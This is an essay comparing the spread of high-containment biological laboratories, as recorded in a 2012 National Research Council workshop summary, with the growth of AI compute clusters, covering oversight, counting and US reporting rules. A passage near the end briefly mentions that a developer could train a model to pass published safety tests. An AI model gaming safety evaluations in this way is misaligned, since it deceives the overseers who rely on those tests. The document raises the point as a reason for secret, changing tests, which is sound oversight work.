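# The 2012 report on the spread of high-containment laboratories as a comparison for AI compute clusters

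## The 2012 report and why it is compared with AI compute clusters

Scientists in high-containment laboratories handle dangerous pathogens, such as the Ebola virus or the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, in rooms and under rules designed to contain them. Countries use these laboratories to diagnose disease, track outbreaks and develop vaccines. Rich countries once ran nearly all of them, but by 2011 many poorer countries were building their own. In July 2011 the National Research Council, the operating arm of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, held an international workshop in Istanbul on this expansion. *Biosecurity Challenges of the Global Expansion of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* (Hottes, Rusek and Sharples, 2012) records what the participants said.

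Companies and governments are now building another kind of expensive and potentially dangerous facility, the compute cluster, in which many AI chips are networked in one place to work as a single machine. People who study AI governance have looked for precedents in older industries, above all nuclear technology. High-containment laboratories are a less familiar precedent, and the 2012 report on the Istanbul workshop is unusually frank about how these laboratories spread and what goes wrong in them.

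### The workshop and its record

Sixty-eight people from 32 countries attended the workshop, which ran from 10 to 13 July 2011. The US State Department's Biosecurity Engagement Program paid for it, the Turkish Academy of Sciences was the local partner, and Adel Mahmoud of Princeton University chaired the planning committee. The sponsor's interest dates from the break-up of the Soviet Union, after which the US Department of Defense paid to secure former Soviet weapons laboratories and turn their staff to peaceful research. American worries later widened, and in 2006 the State Department's programme began to fund related work in other regions. Speaking for the programme at the opening, Sumi Paranjape said that the US government was discussing how to help meet the international need for high-containment laboratories, and that the record of the workshop would inform that discussion.

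The participants were laboratory directors, scientists, engineers and officials. Many belonged to groups that were considering building a laboratory or wanted to improve the one they had. The main reason to take their accounts seriously is that they knew firsthand how these laboratories run. Few had an obvious motive to argue that the world was building too many laboratories.

Alison Hottes, Benjamin Rusek and Fran Sharples were the workshop's rapporteurs, and in the preface they call their report "a factual summary of what occurred at the workshop". The National Academies also publish consensus reports, in which a committee agrees on findings and recommendations, but a workshop summary contains no agreed findings and no recommendations. The committee only planned and convened the meeting, and the views in the summary belong to the individuals who voiced them. Eight outside reviewers commented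 on a draft, but nobody asked them to endorse it. The summary can therefore support a claim that a named speaker, or some of those present, held a view, but not a claim that "the NRC found" or "the NRC recommended" something.

The distinction matters in practice because the participants disagreed and the rapporteurs did not settle their disputes. In the National Academies overview of the discussions, one participant argues that leaving out any available safeguard could be considered irresponsible, given the harm a release of pathogens might cause. Others in the same passage hold that the usual combination of safeguards is needlessly expensive and still does not reduce risk as far as it could. A reader could therefore quote the document in support of either position. The introductory chapter is a partial exception, because the rapporteurs gathered background for it from the talks and from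 published work, and that background is as reliable as those sources.

Mahmoud defended the laboratories in his opening remarks. Between 20 and 30 new diseases, including AIDS, had emerged in the previous 30 years, and he argued that society could not deal with microbes without high-containment research. He acknowledged that lax laboratory practice can itself spread disease and that researchers cannot always predict what an experiment will produce. In a well-known study he cited, scientists added a cytokine, an immune-signalling protein, to a virus and found that mice lost their resistance to mousepox. He saw a choice between stopping science and doing it responsibly, and he supported the latter. He also warned against new standards that would restrict research more than necessary.

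Katsuhisa Furukawa of the Rebuild Japan Initiative, who chaired the next session, sounded more anxious. Speaking four months after the Fukushima nuclear accident, he said the Japanese public had blamed the government and the power companies even though an exceedingly rare combination of events had caused it. According to the National Academies account, he told the participants to expect no forgiveness if something similar happened at a biological laboratory.

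### Biosafety, biosecurity and the four levels

Biosafety means protecting workers, the public and the environment from accidental exposure to pathogens, while biosecurity means preventing the theft or deliberate misuse of pathogens and biotechnology. If a technician catches an infection while working in the laboratory, that is a failure of biosafety. The anthrax letters of 2001, which the FBI concluded were sent by an employee of a US Army laboratory, were a failure of biosecurity. Some languages have one word for both, and in practice the two overlap because well-trained staff who take pride in their work are less likely to cause an accident and more likely to notice a colleague who means harm.

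Laboratories largely follow four standard sets of precautions called biosafety levels, which run from BSL-1 (least strict) to BSL-4 (strictest). A government manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, sets out the US levels. The World Health Organization has its own four levels, which specialists generally regard as somewhat less strict. Every level combines working practices, safety equipment (the primary barrier, which protects the worker) and building features (the secondary barrier, which protects everybody outside). The table lists the requirements that the National Academies rapporteurs took from the US manual's 2009 edition. Each level adds practices and building features to those of the level below.

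| Level | Practices | Safety equipment | Building |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Standard microbiological practice | Coats and gloves; eye and face protection as needed | Bench and sink |
| BSL-2 | Limited access, warning signs, care with needles and blades, a biosafety manual | Safety cabinets for work that causes splashes or aerosols | Autoclave (a steam steriliser) available |
| BSL-3 | Controlled access; decontamination of all waste, and of clothing before laundering | Safety cabinets for all open handling of the pathogen; respirators as needed | Separation from corridors, self-closing double doors, an airlock or anteroom, inward airflow, no recirculation of exhaust air |
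| BSL-4 | Change of clothes on entry, shower on exit, decontamination of all material on its way out | Sealed cabinets for all work, or ordinary safety cabinets together with full-body suits that have their own air supply | Separate building or isolated zone with dedicated air, vacuum and decontamination systems |

Much of what BSL-3 adds concerns air. The laboratory draws air inward so that a pathogen released inside tends to stay there, and the 2009 edition of the manual added that this flow must not reverse even when equipment fails. BSL-3 is meant for agents that can cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled. At BSL-4, a cabinet or suit completely separates the worker from the pathogen. BSL-4 is for agents that pose a high risk of airborne infection in the laboratory, often kill, and have no vaccine or treatment. It is also for related agents whose risk of transmission is not yet known.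 A high-containment laboratory is one that works at either level, and the Istanbul workshop dealt with both.

A biosafety level describes a way of working. Health agencies rank organisms separately, in risk groups also numbered 1 to 4, based on how severe the disease is, how it infects people, how dangerous it is to the community and whether doctors can prevent or treat it. The two sets of numbers match only roughly, because the biosafety level needed also depends heavily on what staff do with the organism. Peter Palese, a virologist at the Mount Sinai School of Medicine in New York, told the workshop that he looks up an organism's risk group before an experiment, then also considers the procedure, the quantity of material and the people who will handle it.

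Palese's own laboratory falls between two of the four levels. He had helped to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus, which the US government later made a select agent, one of the listed pathogens and toxins that only registered and inspected organisations may hold. To let him continue, the National Institutes of Health built him a "BSL 3+" facility, a label for level 3 laboratories with some protections from the level above. It stands on the 17th floor of a building next to Central Park. Palese told the workshop that it had had no incidents and that neighbours had not objected. He took this as proof that cities can house containment laboratories, but a few years without incidents at one laboratory is weak evidence for so broad a claim.

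### Compute clusters and model weights

*GPU Clusters* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) explains in the notes to its database of more than 500 installations that some large collections of AI chips lack the network needed for the most demanding AI work, and that others do work unrelated to AI. Analysts usually state a cluster's capacity in FLOP/s (arithmetic operations per second), which they calculate by multiplying the performance of one chip by the number of chips. The clusters behind frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, hold hundreds of thousands of chips, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank.

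The largest AI data centre in the world is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The research group Epoch AI tracks such sites through satellite images and building permits. It reports in *AI data centers* that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about elevenfold growth every two years.

Operators use clusters both to train models and to run them. In training, the chips process enormous quantities of data and adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its output. Inference means running the finished model to answer users' questions. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) explains that operators have reason to put inference close to users because distance adds delay, whereas training depends far less on location.

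Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, stored as very large matrices. Developers mostly keep them in the data centre, though the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that they sometimes also keep them on their researchers' own hardware. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without having to train it. In a comparison with laboratories, the weights are therefore closest to a stored pathogen sample, because they are what a thief would want. The match is loose, since a copied model still needs chips to run on, while a pathogen needs only a host.

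### The case for comparing them

Both kinds of facility are dual-use, meaning the same equipment and knowledge can be used for good or harm. A laboratory that develops vaccines has pathogens, instruments and skills that an attacker could misuse. The danger from frontier AI lies in what the models can do, and it extends across many fields because the models are general-purpose.

Laboratories and compute clusters are also both physical facilities that a government can inspect. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that outsiders can monitor computing power more easily than data or algorithms, because frontier training needs so much of it in such large clusters. The same reasoning leads many writers to compare AI with nuclear technology instead, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews their work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for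 AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) borrows from nuclear institutions because frontier training is scarce, costly and concentrated, and mentions biotechnology only as one of several other dual-use industries that states already regulate. Preferring the nuclear comparison is reasonable for the very largest training sites, but laboratories become the more useful comparison as facilities multiply and their owners build them for ordinary civilian reasons.

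High-containment laboratories have already multiplied in this way. Speakers in Istanbul listed new ones in Bangladesh, India, Indonesia, China, Brazil and Mexico. More recently, Domestic Preparedness' *Integrating research labs into emergency response* cited a 2023 survey in which over half of the new BSL-4 laboratories were in countries that had never run one. Clusters are at an earlier stage. Pilz and colleagues estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's capacity and China 15%, though their data covered only 10–20% of the total. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, cites University of Oxford researchers who counted only 32 countries with data centres fit for advanced AI. But in May 2025 the United States also made agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to build frontier sites there.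 Researchers must be in the laboratory to work with Ebola virus, but a cluster can be owned and used from abroad. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that the owner may have its headquarters in another country and that customers can reach the machine through the cloud.

Regulation has lagged behind developments in both fields. Participants in the closing session at Istanbul observed that regulation had not always kept up, and that many countries had no national rules for these laboratories. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, still describes laboratory growth that has outpaced transparency and consistent oversight in *Use Cases for Emerging Technologies to Strengthen High-containment Laboratory Governance*. In AI, *AI Model Registries* (2024) called the regulatory environment for frontier models "abnormally undeveloped", and *An International Agreement to Prevent the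 Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) acknowledged that the political will for its proposed treaty did not yet exist. In August 2026, Brookings still treated it as an open question whether clusters abroad would need new governance frameworks.

Some AI writing already draws on laboratory regulation. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, 2023) and *AI Model Registries* cite the US registration of select agents as a precedent. *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023) examines that programme in detail, and *Biosafety regulations BMBL and their relevance for AI* (Stepanlos, 2023) discusses the biosafety manual. No published work appears to apply the Istanbul summary to compute clusters, so any lesson drawn from it for clusters is an inference that none of the 68 participants made or endorsed. How far such a lesson holds depends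 on why countries and companies want their own facilities, who counts and oversees those facilities, and how their safeguards fail.

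## Why countries build their own facilities, and what upkeep costs them

### Reasons to own a laboratory

Jennifer Gaudioso of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, pointed out in Istanbul that most high-containment laboratories are built because somebody needs to diagnose or study a disease. According to Hottes and colleagues, she said that a university may also want a laboratory to attract outside funding, and a government may want one for national prestige or to help its biotechnology industry grow. Others added that private companies sometimes run BSL-3 laboratories at a loss because this helps them win government contracts.

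Money seems to matter at least as much as need. In *The global proliferation of high-containment biological laboratories*, Peters (2018) listed 86 states that had such laboratories or were building them. The list included every country that a leading stock-market index classes as developed or emerging, and she concluded that most states with the means to build these laboratories do so. She acknowledged that a correlation cannot prove the cause. Rich countries also have more research universities and drug companies, and many spent heavily on defence against bioterrorism after the attacks of September 2001.

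The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations add some pressure to build. They require every country to be able to analyse samples during an outbreak, though a country can meet this duty through an agreement with a neighbour. Many participants replied that shipping samples is so difficult that a country that wants access to a laboratory has to build one. The National Academies' *Developing Norms for the Provision of Biological Laboratories in Low-Resource Contexts* (2019), the record of a follow-up workshop in Amsterdam, describes their complaints about paperwork, long delays and approvals from several officials, any of whom could block a shipment. In a crisis, staff without a suitable laboratory do the work in whatever rooms they have. Some participants wanted planners to weigh the danger of such improvised work against the danger of another laboratory that holds pathogens.

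Distrust between countries would remain even if shipping were easier. During the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, wealthy countries that produced vaccine promised to share it with poorer ones. Gaudioso recounted that they kept the promise only after scientists had cut the recommended number of adult doses from two to one and the virus had proved milder than first feared. By then they needed less vaccine themselves. A containment laboratory can help a country make its own vaccine, though it is not enough by itself. Egypt began vaccinating poultry against avian influenza with imported vaccine, and Hottes and colleagues describe how its veterinary vaccine institute was upgrading a laboratory to BSL-3 to make vaccine against local strains. Some countries also prefer to keep biological materials at home because they worry about losing the intellectual property. One participant saw the merits of regional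 laboratories but put a country's right to protect its own citizens first.

Gaudioso gave her own employer, Sandia, as an example of an institution that chose not to build. Sandia and its sister laboratory, Los Alamos, both considered biology a priority. Los Alamos built a BSL-3 laboratory, which was still not working seven years later. Sandia thought one would be too expensive and had little interest in select agents, so it found partners and invested in molecular techniques such as genetic sequencing. It went on to help investigate the 2001 anthrax letters, but a footnote in the workshop summary adds that Los Alamos did too, which weakens the contrast. Both institutions could also rely on partners within one rich country, which is much easier than sending samples across a border, as some governments must.

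### The tuberculosis estimate

The number of laboratories a country needs depends heavily on how it tests for disease. In the traditional test for tuberculosis, technicians grow bacteria from a patient's sample until there are enough to identify, and anyone who inhales those bacteria may catch the disease. The Stop TB Partnership, an international alliance, therefore recommended one BSL-3 laboratory for every 500,000 to 1 million people. For a world population of about 6.8 billion, that comes to between 6,800 and 13,600 laboratories, though Gaudioso gave the upper figure as 13,000. Peters could later document only about 3,200 high-containment laboratories of every kind, so tuberculosis diagnosis alone would have required at least twice as many.

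Molecular tests detect the bacterium's genetic material, so technicians don't have to grow it and can generally work outside a BSL-3 laboratory. By 2011 the Stop TB Partnership and the World Health Organization were promoting these tests. They may need chemicals that are hard to obtain, and they are less flexible than growing the organism. Still, a planner who followed the original recommendation literally would have built thousands of laboratories just as much of the need for them was disappearing.

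Participants disagreed about whether molecular tests would slow construction in general. Some expected demand to fall, while others thought every country or institute would want its own laboratory anyway. One suggested that countries increasingly wanted laboratories for research into cures, which faster diagnostic tests do not replace. Peters found that close to 40 of the 86 states in her data had described recent construction. The data are too patchy to settle the disagreement, but they show little sign that better tests had ended the building boom.

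### Money for building and money for upkeep

The Australian Animal Health Laboratory in Geelong, a large facility, opened in 1985 and cost A$200 million to build. Greg Smith, who worked there, told the workshop that replacing it would cost A$650–700 million. According to Hottes and colleagues, it employed 60 full-time engineers and cost $6.8 million a year to maintain and run, only about 1% of the replacement cost. That is some $113,000 per engineer, so the figure probably leaves out most of the scientific work. It also seems to leave out major refits. The laboratory had just spent $25 million on new control and monitoring systems, and Smith expected changing standards to require more. Building work was much more expensive because research had to continue during it.

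Poorer countries often depend on donors, and several participants said that money for construction was much easier to find than money for maintenance, because funders regard maintenance as overhead and struggle to measure what they get for it. Elaborate designs can add to the owner's maintenance costs, and architects and engineering consultants gain from them because they typically receive a percentage of a facility's cost. Sunee Sirivichayakul of Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok said that running costs were high even when few people were using the laboratory. Many diagnostic laboratories need full containment only a small fraction of the time, and their funding tends to shrink between outbreaks.

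Some facilities have managed the upkeep. A research centre in the Gabonese rainforest had operated since 1979, although it had to make its own liquid nitrogen and keep two generators for its freezers. Its representative, Jean-Paul Gonzalez, credited relatively secure funding (an oil company paid 65% of the budget), good partners and political stability. When Canada offered the Kyrgyz Republic a laboratory, it tried to plan for upkeep from the start. The designers used local materials, chose a simpler ventilation system and drew up a plan for long-term finance, but the project was put on hold because of Kyrgyz politics before anyone could test the approach.

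At the 2018 Amsterdam workshop, 21 participants from 19 organisations, mostly funders, discussed the consequences of building without such plans. The National Academies proceedings describe laboratories in places with too little need for them, too little money to run them or unreliable supplies, and say that some had become "degraded, disused, and unsafe and unsecure". The number of such laboratories appeared to be rising, though nobody had counted them properly. Institutions in the United States had made similar mistakes, building laboratories without appreciating how much they would cost to keep running.

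Commercial compute clusters are less exposed to this problem because customers pay to use them. Public clusters are more like the laboratories. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) collected 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that nearly all those described as supercomputers were public or public-private ventures. If a government builds one without a budget to replace its chips, the machine will quickly fall behind, since record capacity more than triples every year at the growth rate Epoch AI reports for the largest sites. A run-down laboratory may still have pathogens in its freezers, whereas an outdated cluster is mainly a waste of money unless its operators also neglect the security of valuable model weights.

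### Local opposition

Hottes and colleagues list four completed laboratories that local opposition had kept from doing the BSL-4 work they were built for: Boston University's National Emerging Infectious Diseases Laboratories, a public health laboratory in Etobicoke, Ontario, and two in Japan, one owned by the research institute RIKEN and the other by the National Institute of Infectious Diseases (NIID). The NIID laboratory had stood in a Tokyo suburb since the early 1980s. Masayuki Saijo, who worked for NIID, said the institute held seminars for residents and had put members of the local municipalities on its safety committee.

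At least two of the four have since opened. Japan's health ministry approved the National Institute of Infectious Diseases for BSL-4 work in 2015, more than 30 years after the laboratory was built, and the institute imported Ebola virus and four other dangerous viruses in 2019. Peters's 2018 description of Japan's facilities as barred from such work was out of date. Boston's health commission gave final approval to the laboratory there in December 2017.

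Opposition can also limit what a laboratory does after it opens. The government built the Geelong laboratory to diagnose foot-and-mouth disease and produce a vaccine, but farmers and ranchers objected so strongly that the laboratory had never brought in the virus. Smith still described community support as strong, and attributed it to the laboratory's long record of safe operation.

Many people at the workshop thought communities were reacting to perceived dangers rather than real ones. Many of them ran laboratories, so they had an interest in thinking this. Several also admitted that there was often too little evidence to assess the risks, which makes it hard to dismiss the neighbours' fears. One participant made a more useful suggestion, drawn from an organisation that had sent its top leaders to answer residents' questions before it finalised its plans or spent money.

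People who oppose data centres usually object to the effects of normal operation, whereas neighbours of a BSL-4 laboratory fear that containment will fail. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) warn in *AI Compute Sovereignty* that attracting data centres increases a country's use of energy, water and land, which affects the surrounding area. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a plan to annex land for a large data centre called Project Blue after residents protested about its demand for water and electricity. A developer could address many of these objections with more efficient cooling or its own power supply, but neither would make the AI models inside any safer. Rejecting a data centre also limits a country less than rejecting a laboratory. A company turned away from one town can often serve the same customers from another, but Japan spent decades without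 a laboratory in which its scientists could study live Ebola virus.

### National AI computing programmes

Governments give familiar reasons for wanting their own compute clusters. Richardson and colleagues report that India's data centre policy stresses protecting national interests, and that the European Commission calls domestic data centres essential to European sovereignty. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* adds jobs, investment and the power to enforce local law. Distrust is a prominent reason here too. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* describes governments investing heavily to avoid depending too much on foreign AI providers, and a growing market of companies offering to help, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. These companies, like the consultants who design laboratories, profit when a government decides it needs more facilities.

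Few countries have much AI hardware so far. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu examined nine leading cloud companies with about 70% of the world market, checking each of their cloud regions (groups of large, connected data centres) for AI chips. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of 225 regions had them. Those regions were in 33 countries, one more than in the Oxford count that ITU cites. Only 24 of the countries had chips suited to training, and the other nine could only run finished models. The United States had 26 of the regions, China 22 and the EU 27. Brazil was the only host in South America, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

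These figures show where companies offer AI chips but not how many they have, so a small site counts the same as a large one. They also leave out private clusters, smaller cloud companies and government machines. There are probably few host countries, but counting regions is a poor way to measure how far one country is ahead of another.

Hosting a data centre does not give a government full control of it. Hawkins and colleagues distinguish three kinds of compute sovereignty, based on where the data centre is, the nationality of the company that owns it and the nationality of the company that supplied its chips. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have both of the first two kinds. Most of the chips come from Nvidia, an American company, regardless of who owns the data centre. The operator's nationality also matters because a government can make legal demands of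 its own companies abroad. Richardson and colleagues found that US companies operated only 18% of the foreign projects in their collection but 48% by investment value, and 56% of the value among projects with reported AI uses. These estimates are rough because the researchers could not identify an operator for more than half of the projects.

The difficulty of shipping samples has no close equivalent in computing. A researcher in Nairobi can rent chips in Frankfurt and get results without sending anything through customs. Some governments and companies want to keep sensitive data at home, much as some countries want to keep their biological materials, but for most work there is less practical reason to own a cluster than to own a laboratory. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that for countries behind the technological frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than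 sovereignty. In a paper on AI sovereignty, Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", an approach close to Sandia's, in which governments work out where they depend on others, spread their purchases among suppliers and form alliances.

However, renting has a political weakness, which became obvious in June 2026. The US government ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, the company shut both down for every customer, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide about two weeks later (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). During the shutdown, Austria urged the EU to consider hosting Anthropic in Europe (Stanciuc, 2026,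 *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe*). *Data dive* (Adshead, 2026) describes a wave of measures that the EU and Britain were introducing by early July to support their own technology.

This closely resembles what happened with the H1N1 vaccine, when foreigners also learned that a supplier's government could put its own concerns first. But the order withheld the models themselves, so a country with its own cluster and no copy of the weights would still have had to use something else. A government worried about another cut-off therefore needs a good model that it can run itself, as well as enough chips to run it. Hosting Anthropic's data centres in Europe might not have helped either, since the company would have remained subject to American law.

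### Cheaper tests and cheaper AI

Falling costs are making it easier to run a capable model on a small cluster. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop. These are costs of using models, and cheaper chips may account for part of the fall, so the drop in cost doesn't translate directly into a drop in the number of chips needed. Still, a government that can't afford to match the best models one year may be able to run equally capable ones soon afterwards.

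Molecular tests also let people do the same job in a cheaper facility, because they don't require growing the live pathogen. A clinic that switches from growing tuberculosis bacteria to detecting their genes needs less containment because its staff face less danger. But an AI model that becomes efficient enough to run on a small cluster keeps its abilities, including any that could help an attacker. More people can then run it, in places that are harder to find than a giant data centre.

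A cheaper method for tuberculosis made thousands of planned laboratories unnecessary, but cheaper AI has not reduced demand for giant data centres. Developers use the savings to train and run more capable models, and the largest sites have kept growing. The newest capabilities still appear first in a few very large clusters, while older ones spread to many smaller machines.

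## Who counts the facilities and who oversees them

### Counting laboratories

In 2011 nobody knew how many BSL-3 laboratories the United States had. The available figures came from the government's register of laboratories that held select agents. According to Hottes and colleagues, Gaudioso told the Istanbul workshop that the number of BSL-3 laboratories on this register had risen from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008. The number of organisations running them rose more slowly, from 150 to 242, so the average organisation went from fewer than three laboratories to nearly six. An appendix to the workshop summary gives a figure of 1,495 for 2010, but this does not continue the earlier series because it includes every laboratory registered with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, whatever its biosafety level.

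The register is a poor guide to BSL-3 laboratories because a laboratory must register if it holds pathogens classed as select agents, whatever its biosafety level. Growing tuberculosis bacteria may require BSL-3 precautions, but the bacterium is not a select agent, so a laboratory that grows it does not have to notify any central authority. The register also includes laboratories that handle select agents at BSL-2, which is allowed for some of them, and some laboratories outside the United States. BSL-3 laboratories did become more common, though. The number of states with a public health laboratory that had BSL-3 space rose from 12 in 1998 to 46 by 2007.

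No one was responsible for deciding how many laboratories the country needed, either. According to the appendix in Hottes and colleagues, each federal agency built or funded laboratories to suit its own research, and no agency oversaw the total. Universities and companies that used private money generally had no established criteria for when or where to build.

BSL-4 laboratories were few enough to list by name. The workshop summary's "selected" list has 24 in operation, and Hottes and colleagues add in a footnote that BSL-3 laboratories are harder to track. Counts of BSL-4 laboratories still differed. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) compares two American totals for 2008, 12 and five. The higher total included three laboratories under construction and two whose status nobody had confirmed. Without those it falls to seven, so most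 of the gap came from deciding what to count.

The same problem affects the world totals. King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* found 69 BSL-4 laboratories in 27 countries, of which 51 were operating, three were under construction and 15 were planned. Two years earlier the same project had found 59. SIPRI cites a newer study, based on 2024 data, that found 110 in 34 countries, and presents this as a rise from 69. But the King's College total already included every planned laboratory its researchers knew of. Differences in method probably account for much of the increase, since 41 more laboratories are unlikely to have appeared in about a year. Garbuglia and colleagues note that the World Health Organization has reported only 43, and that no comprehensive international registry exists.

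The newer study found 3,515 BSL-3 laboratories in 149 countries, nearly half of them in the United States. Only 27% had any public information about their location or the pathogens they study. In 2022, CSET searched scientific papers for BSL-3 laboratories and found them in just 57 countries, according to *The Role of BSL-3 Laboratories in Pandemic Preparedness*. CSET's *Mapping Biosafety Level 3 Laboratories by Publications* attributes the low figure partly to diagnostic laboratories, such as those built in Kyrgyzstan and Zambia to test for tuberculosis, which seldom publish.

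### The laboratory in Reedley

In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose sticking out of a warehouse, which broke the building code. Inside she found laboratory equipment, chemicals and freezers with thousands of vials, some labelled in a code that nobody ever deciphered, according to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Select Committee In-Depth Video Outlining Investigation into Biolab in Reedley California* (2023). The CDC counted "at least 20 potentially infectious agents", including HIV and the deadliest form of malaria, the committee reported when it issued a subpoena in the case.

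Neither HIV nor the malaria parasite is a select agent. If the other vials held no select agents either, the select agent programme had no reason to know about the warehouse, and the gap in oversight was in what the rules covered. But some vials were labelled "Ebola", and possessing that virus without registration would have been a crime. Nobody can now say whether the warehouse held select agents. Bochen Han of the South China Morning Post reported that the CDC had declined to test unlabelled samples, citing protocol, and that the committee said this made it impossible to assess the danger fully. The CDC told Newsweek that it "strongly disputes" the committee's criticism.

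A court has since convicted Jia Bei Zhu of operating the laboratory. ABC30's *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026) describes a motion for a new trial, and KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026) reports a further delay in October. The case prompted a bill in Congress to strengthen federal oversight of high-containment laboratories. *Rep. Kiley Urges House Leadership to Advance Bipartisan Bill*, from the Office of Rep. Kiley, urges a vote on the bill and cites a second laboratory in Las Vegas that the FBI believes may be linked to the first.

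### How the select agent programme works

Congress created the programme in 1996 to control the transport of dangerous pathogens. After the attacks of 2001, it extended the rules to anyone who possesses or uses these pathogens. An organisation applies to the CDC or, for animal and plant diseases, the US Department of Agriculture. It registers for particular pathogens and must apply again before adding another. It also appoints a responsible official to make sure staff follow the rules, and it writes plans for security, biosafety and emergencies.

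The FBI checks the background of everyone who will have access. When the workshop summary appeared, a clearance lasted three years and covered one institution and specified pathogens, so a scientist who changed jobs needed a new one. Inspectors visited most laboratories every three years and BSL-4 laboratories every year. Anderson-Samways and Acharya add that inspectors visit at least once between renewals, often without warning.

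If inspectors find serious problems, the CDC can suspend or revoke an organisation's registration, either for all its work or only for certain pathogens or experiments. It can also refer the case to the FBI or to the health department's inspector general, who in 2011 could fine an individual up to $250,000 and an organisation up to $500,000 per violation. The most serious offences carried up to five years in prison. By June 2011 the inspector general had collected $2,127,000 from 16 organisations, an average of about $133,000 each. That is a small sum for a large university, so the threat of losing permission to work is probably the stronger deterrent.

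Registration did not guarantee good practice. Hottes and colleagues cite a 2006 audit of 15 universities. Eight had weaknesses in their inventories, six had weak security plans and six had problems controlling access. A separate audit that year criticised the Department of Agriculture itself for inadequate inspections and for using an out-of-date list of people with access.

### The programme as a model for AI

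In a 2023 study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Anderson-Samways and Acharya examined what AI regulators could learn from this. They read government reviews and academic papers, and interviewed three former CDC officials who had worked on the programme as inspectors. One had since become a senior official at a high-containment laboratory that the programme inspects.

They conclude, based mainly on two sets of figures, that the programme has probably made the country safer. From 2003 to 2016, when about 300 organisations were registered, the programme suspended or revoked the registrations of 10. It also requires special permission for a few kinds of experiment, such as making a pathogen resistant to a drug when this could make the disease harder to control. Between 2014 and 2021 it received 113 requests for permission. Only 20 of the proposed experiments needed it, and officials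 refused eight of those.

Officials refused 40% of the restricted experiments, which suggests they were willing to say no. The 10 suspensions in 14 years are less impressive, because they amount to roughly one organisation in 400 each year. Neither figure measures how many accidents or thefts the programme prevented, and all three interviewees had helped to run it. Anderson-Samways and Acharya acknowledge that their assessment is their own judgement, based on limited evidence. They also report complaints that the rules hold back useful research. One scientist was facing a year's wait for registration, and in surveys from 2004 and 2005 about 40% of select agent researchers said they had spent research money on security upgrades.

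The study's main lesson for AI is that developing the riskiest models should require a licence, while other developers should not need one. Most licensing rules apply when a company sells or uses a finished product, but the select agent rules also cover research, because a pathogen is dangerous as soon as somebody has it. A thief could likewise steal a dangerous AI model before its developer released it. The study also concludes that government inspectors can understand advanced research if they get regular training and outside advice, but warns that a regulator may struggle to hire because AI companies pay so well.

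Its most serious criticism is that the programme works from a list, which suits known dangers with known precautions but does not cover pathogens that have yet to be engineered. In 2010 a National Research Council committee considered whether regulators could instead judge danger from a pathogen's genetic sequence, and concluded that reliable predictions were decades away. Anderson-Samways and Acharya expect the same difficulty with AI, since developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. They prefer the Canadian system, which keeps a list of especially dangerous pathogens but also requires other laboratories researching human pathogens to assess the risks of their work before they get a licence. Where nobody can assess the risk well enough, they suggest slowing or pausing development.

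The researchers also warn that organisations can prepare for an inspection. A study of about 2,250 violations found that unannounced visits uncovered more high-risk violations than scheduled visits did. An AI developer could similarly train a model to pass a published safety test, so they recommend keeping some tests secret and changing them often.

The study is about developers and models and does not propose a register of data centres. The closest equivalent of select agent registration would be a register of everyone who holds the weights of a dangerous model. It would have the same weakness as the select agent programme, because someone would first have to determine which models were dangerous.

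### The American reporting rule for clusters

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large enough computing cluster to report its existence, location and computing power to the Department of Commerce. The requirement depended on the hardware and covered machines in a single data centre, joined by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

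Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip at the time, can perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. At that speed, it takes about 100,000 chips to reach 10^20 operations per second. The H100 is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise, so about 50,000 chips are enough. The order did not specify a format, so the owner of 70,000 H100s could have argued that the duty did not apply.

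The order also required companies to report the training of any model that took more than 10^26 operations in total. A cluster at the order's speed threshold for clusters could perform that many in about 12 days if every chip ran at full speed, or in about a month at the 40% of full speed that real training runs often achieve. A slower cluster could do the same work in a few months without its owner having to report the cluster, although the developer would still have had to report the model.

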